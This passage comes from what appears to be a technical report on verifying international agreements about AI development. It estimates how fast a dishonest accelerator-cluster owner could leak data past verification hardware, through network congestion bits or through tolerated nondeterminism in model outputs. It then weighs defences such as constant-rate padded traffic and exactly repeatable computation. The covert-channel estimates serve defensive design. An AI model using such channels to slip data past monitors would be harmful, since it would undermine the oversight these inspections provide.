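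These figures apply only if someone can watch all the ports. The owner probably can, since it runs the network, but an outsider who taps one cable can't.

The budget also protects only large secrets, because a 256-bit key could leak in 43 seconds at 6 bits per second. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor itself generates the session keys and loads them into the encryption hardware, so a malicious program on the accelerator should never have access to them.

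Whether 49 megabits per second breaks a limit depends on what the limit is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests special network equipment that restricts a group of accelerators to either a very low speed, such as 1 megabit per second, or a normal one, such as 400 gigabits per second. The main aim is to slow large training runs, for example by a factor of 100. Through its congestion bits, a full-speed link to an approved partner could leak data to an undeclared listener at 49 times the low speed. That would still be too slow for ordinary training. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, each accelerator sends 276 gigabytes per training step, which would take more than 12 hours at 49 megabits per second. Copying a finished model is much easier, because the owner has to do it only once.

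The congestion bits are also much less of a threat on a link restricted to 1 megabit per second. The link can carry only about 31 of these packets per second, so two bits in each would leak at most 61 bits per second.

If the accelerators serve customers, their replies may leak more than the headers. Running the same model on the same input can give slightly different results, so inspectors who repeat the calculation have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a dishonest owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, or one terabyte in under three days. That is about 200 bits per second for each accelerator, more than 30 times the maximum rate of the slow six-bit field. A gate at the network card can't close this channel by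 cleaning headers. The researchers suggest making the calculations exactly repeatable, so that the owner would have no variation in which to hide data.

### Constant-rate sending at 800 gigabits per second

Fixed header values don't hide packet sizes, timing or volume, but a constant-rate stream would. At 800 gigabits per second, the wait for the next packet would be negligible. The port would always run at its full rate, like a MACsec privacy channel that takes up a whole link. It would carry 8.6 petabytes a day in each direction, or 864 exabytes across 100,000 ports.

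Much of this would be padding. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model takes 20 seconds per training step. Each accelerator sends 276 gigabytes in that time, while the constant-rate port sends 2,000. Only 14 percent of the traffic is real. A lower rate wastes less but slows the job:

| Constant rate | Sent per day, each direction | Time to send 276 GB | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s | 8.6 PB | 2.8 s | 10 s |
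| 400 Gb/s | 4.3 PB | 5.5 s | 20 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 1.1 PB | 22 s | 80 s |
| 10 Gb/s | 108 TB | 3.7 min | 13 min |

At 100 gigabits per second, sending the gradients alone would take longer than the original 20-second step. At 400 gigabits per second, it would take 5.5 seconds, and the job could overlap part of that time with computation.

Encryption should add little work. By Petrie and Aarne's method, running it at full speed in both directions would take the equivalent of about 0.8 percent of an H100's computing power. The network is a bigger expense. Operators often save money by building networks that can't carry every port's full traffic at once, assuming that not all machines will be busy together. Constant-rate sending keeps every port busy, so the operator would need more switches and cables or a lower rate.

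Readable addresses increase the overhead of hiding traffic, as they do on a switched NVLink network. Hiding which of 64 accelerators are exchanging data would require each one to send 12.7 gigabits per second to each of the other 63. Passing 276 gigabytes of gradients around a ring would then take nearly three minutes, while exchanging pieces directly would still take about 2.8 seconds. Direct exchange wouldn't help as much with models that send tokens to different experts, because some experts receive far more tokens than others.

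As with NVLink, the operator could avoid dividing the bandwidth by trusting the switches to decrypt the traffic. Petrie and Aarne already require decryption in switches that do part of the arithmetic, such as adding up gradients, and would give those switches their own guarantee processors. Every switch that decrypts traffic would need the same physical protection as the accelerators.

Constant-rate sending can be compatible with the guarantees if the gate adds padding after the guarantee processor has examined the traffic. The processor still sees the real pattern, while anyone outside sees a steady stream. Inspectors who rely on taps further out would lose the real pattern as evidence.

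A gate could also choose from a few rates, as in the hourly schedule for IP-TFS, but make the choice when the cluster forms and keep it until the job ends. With four rates, an observer would learn at most two bits per job from the choice, in addition to the job's start and end times.
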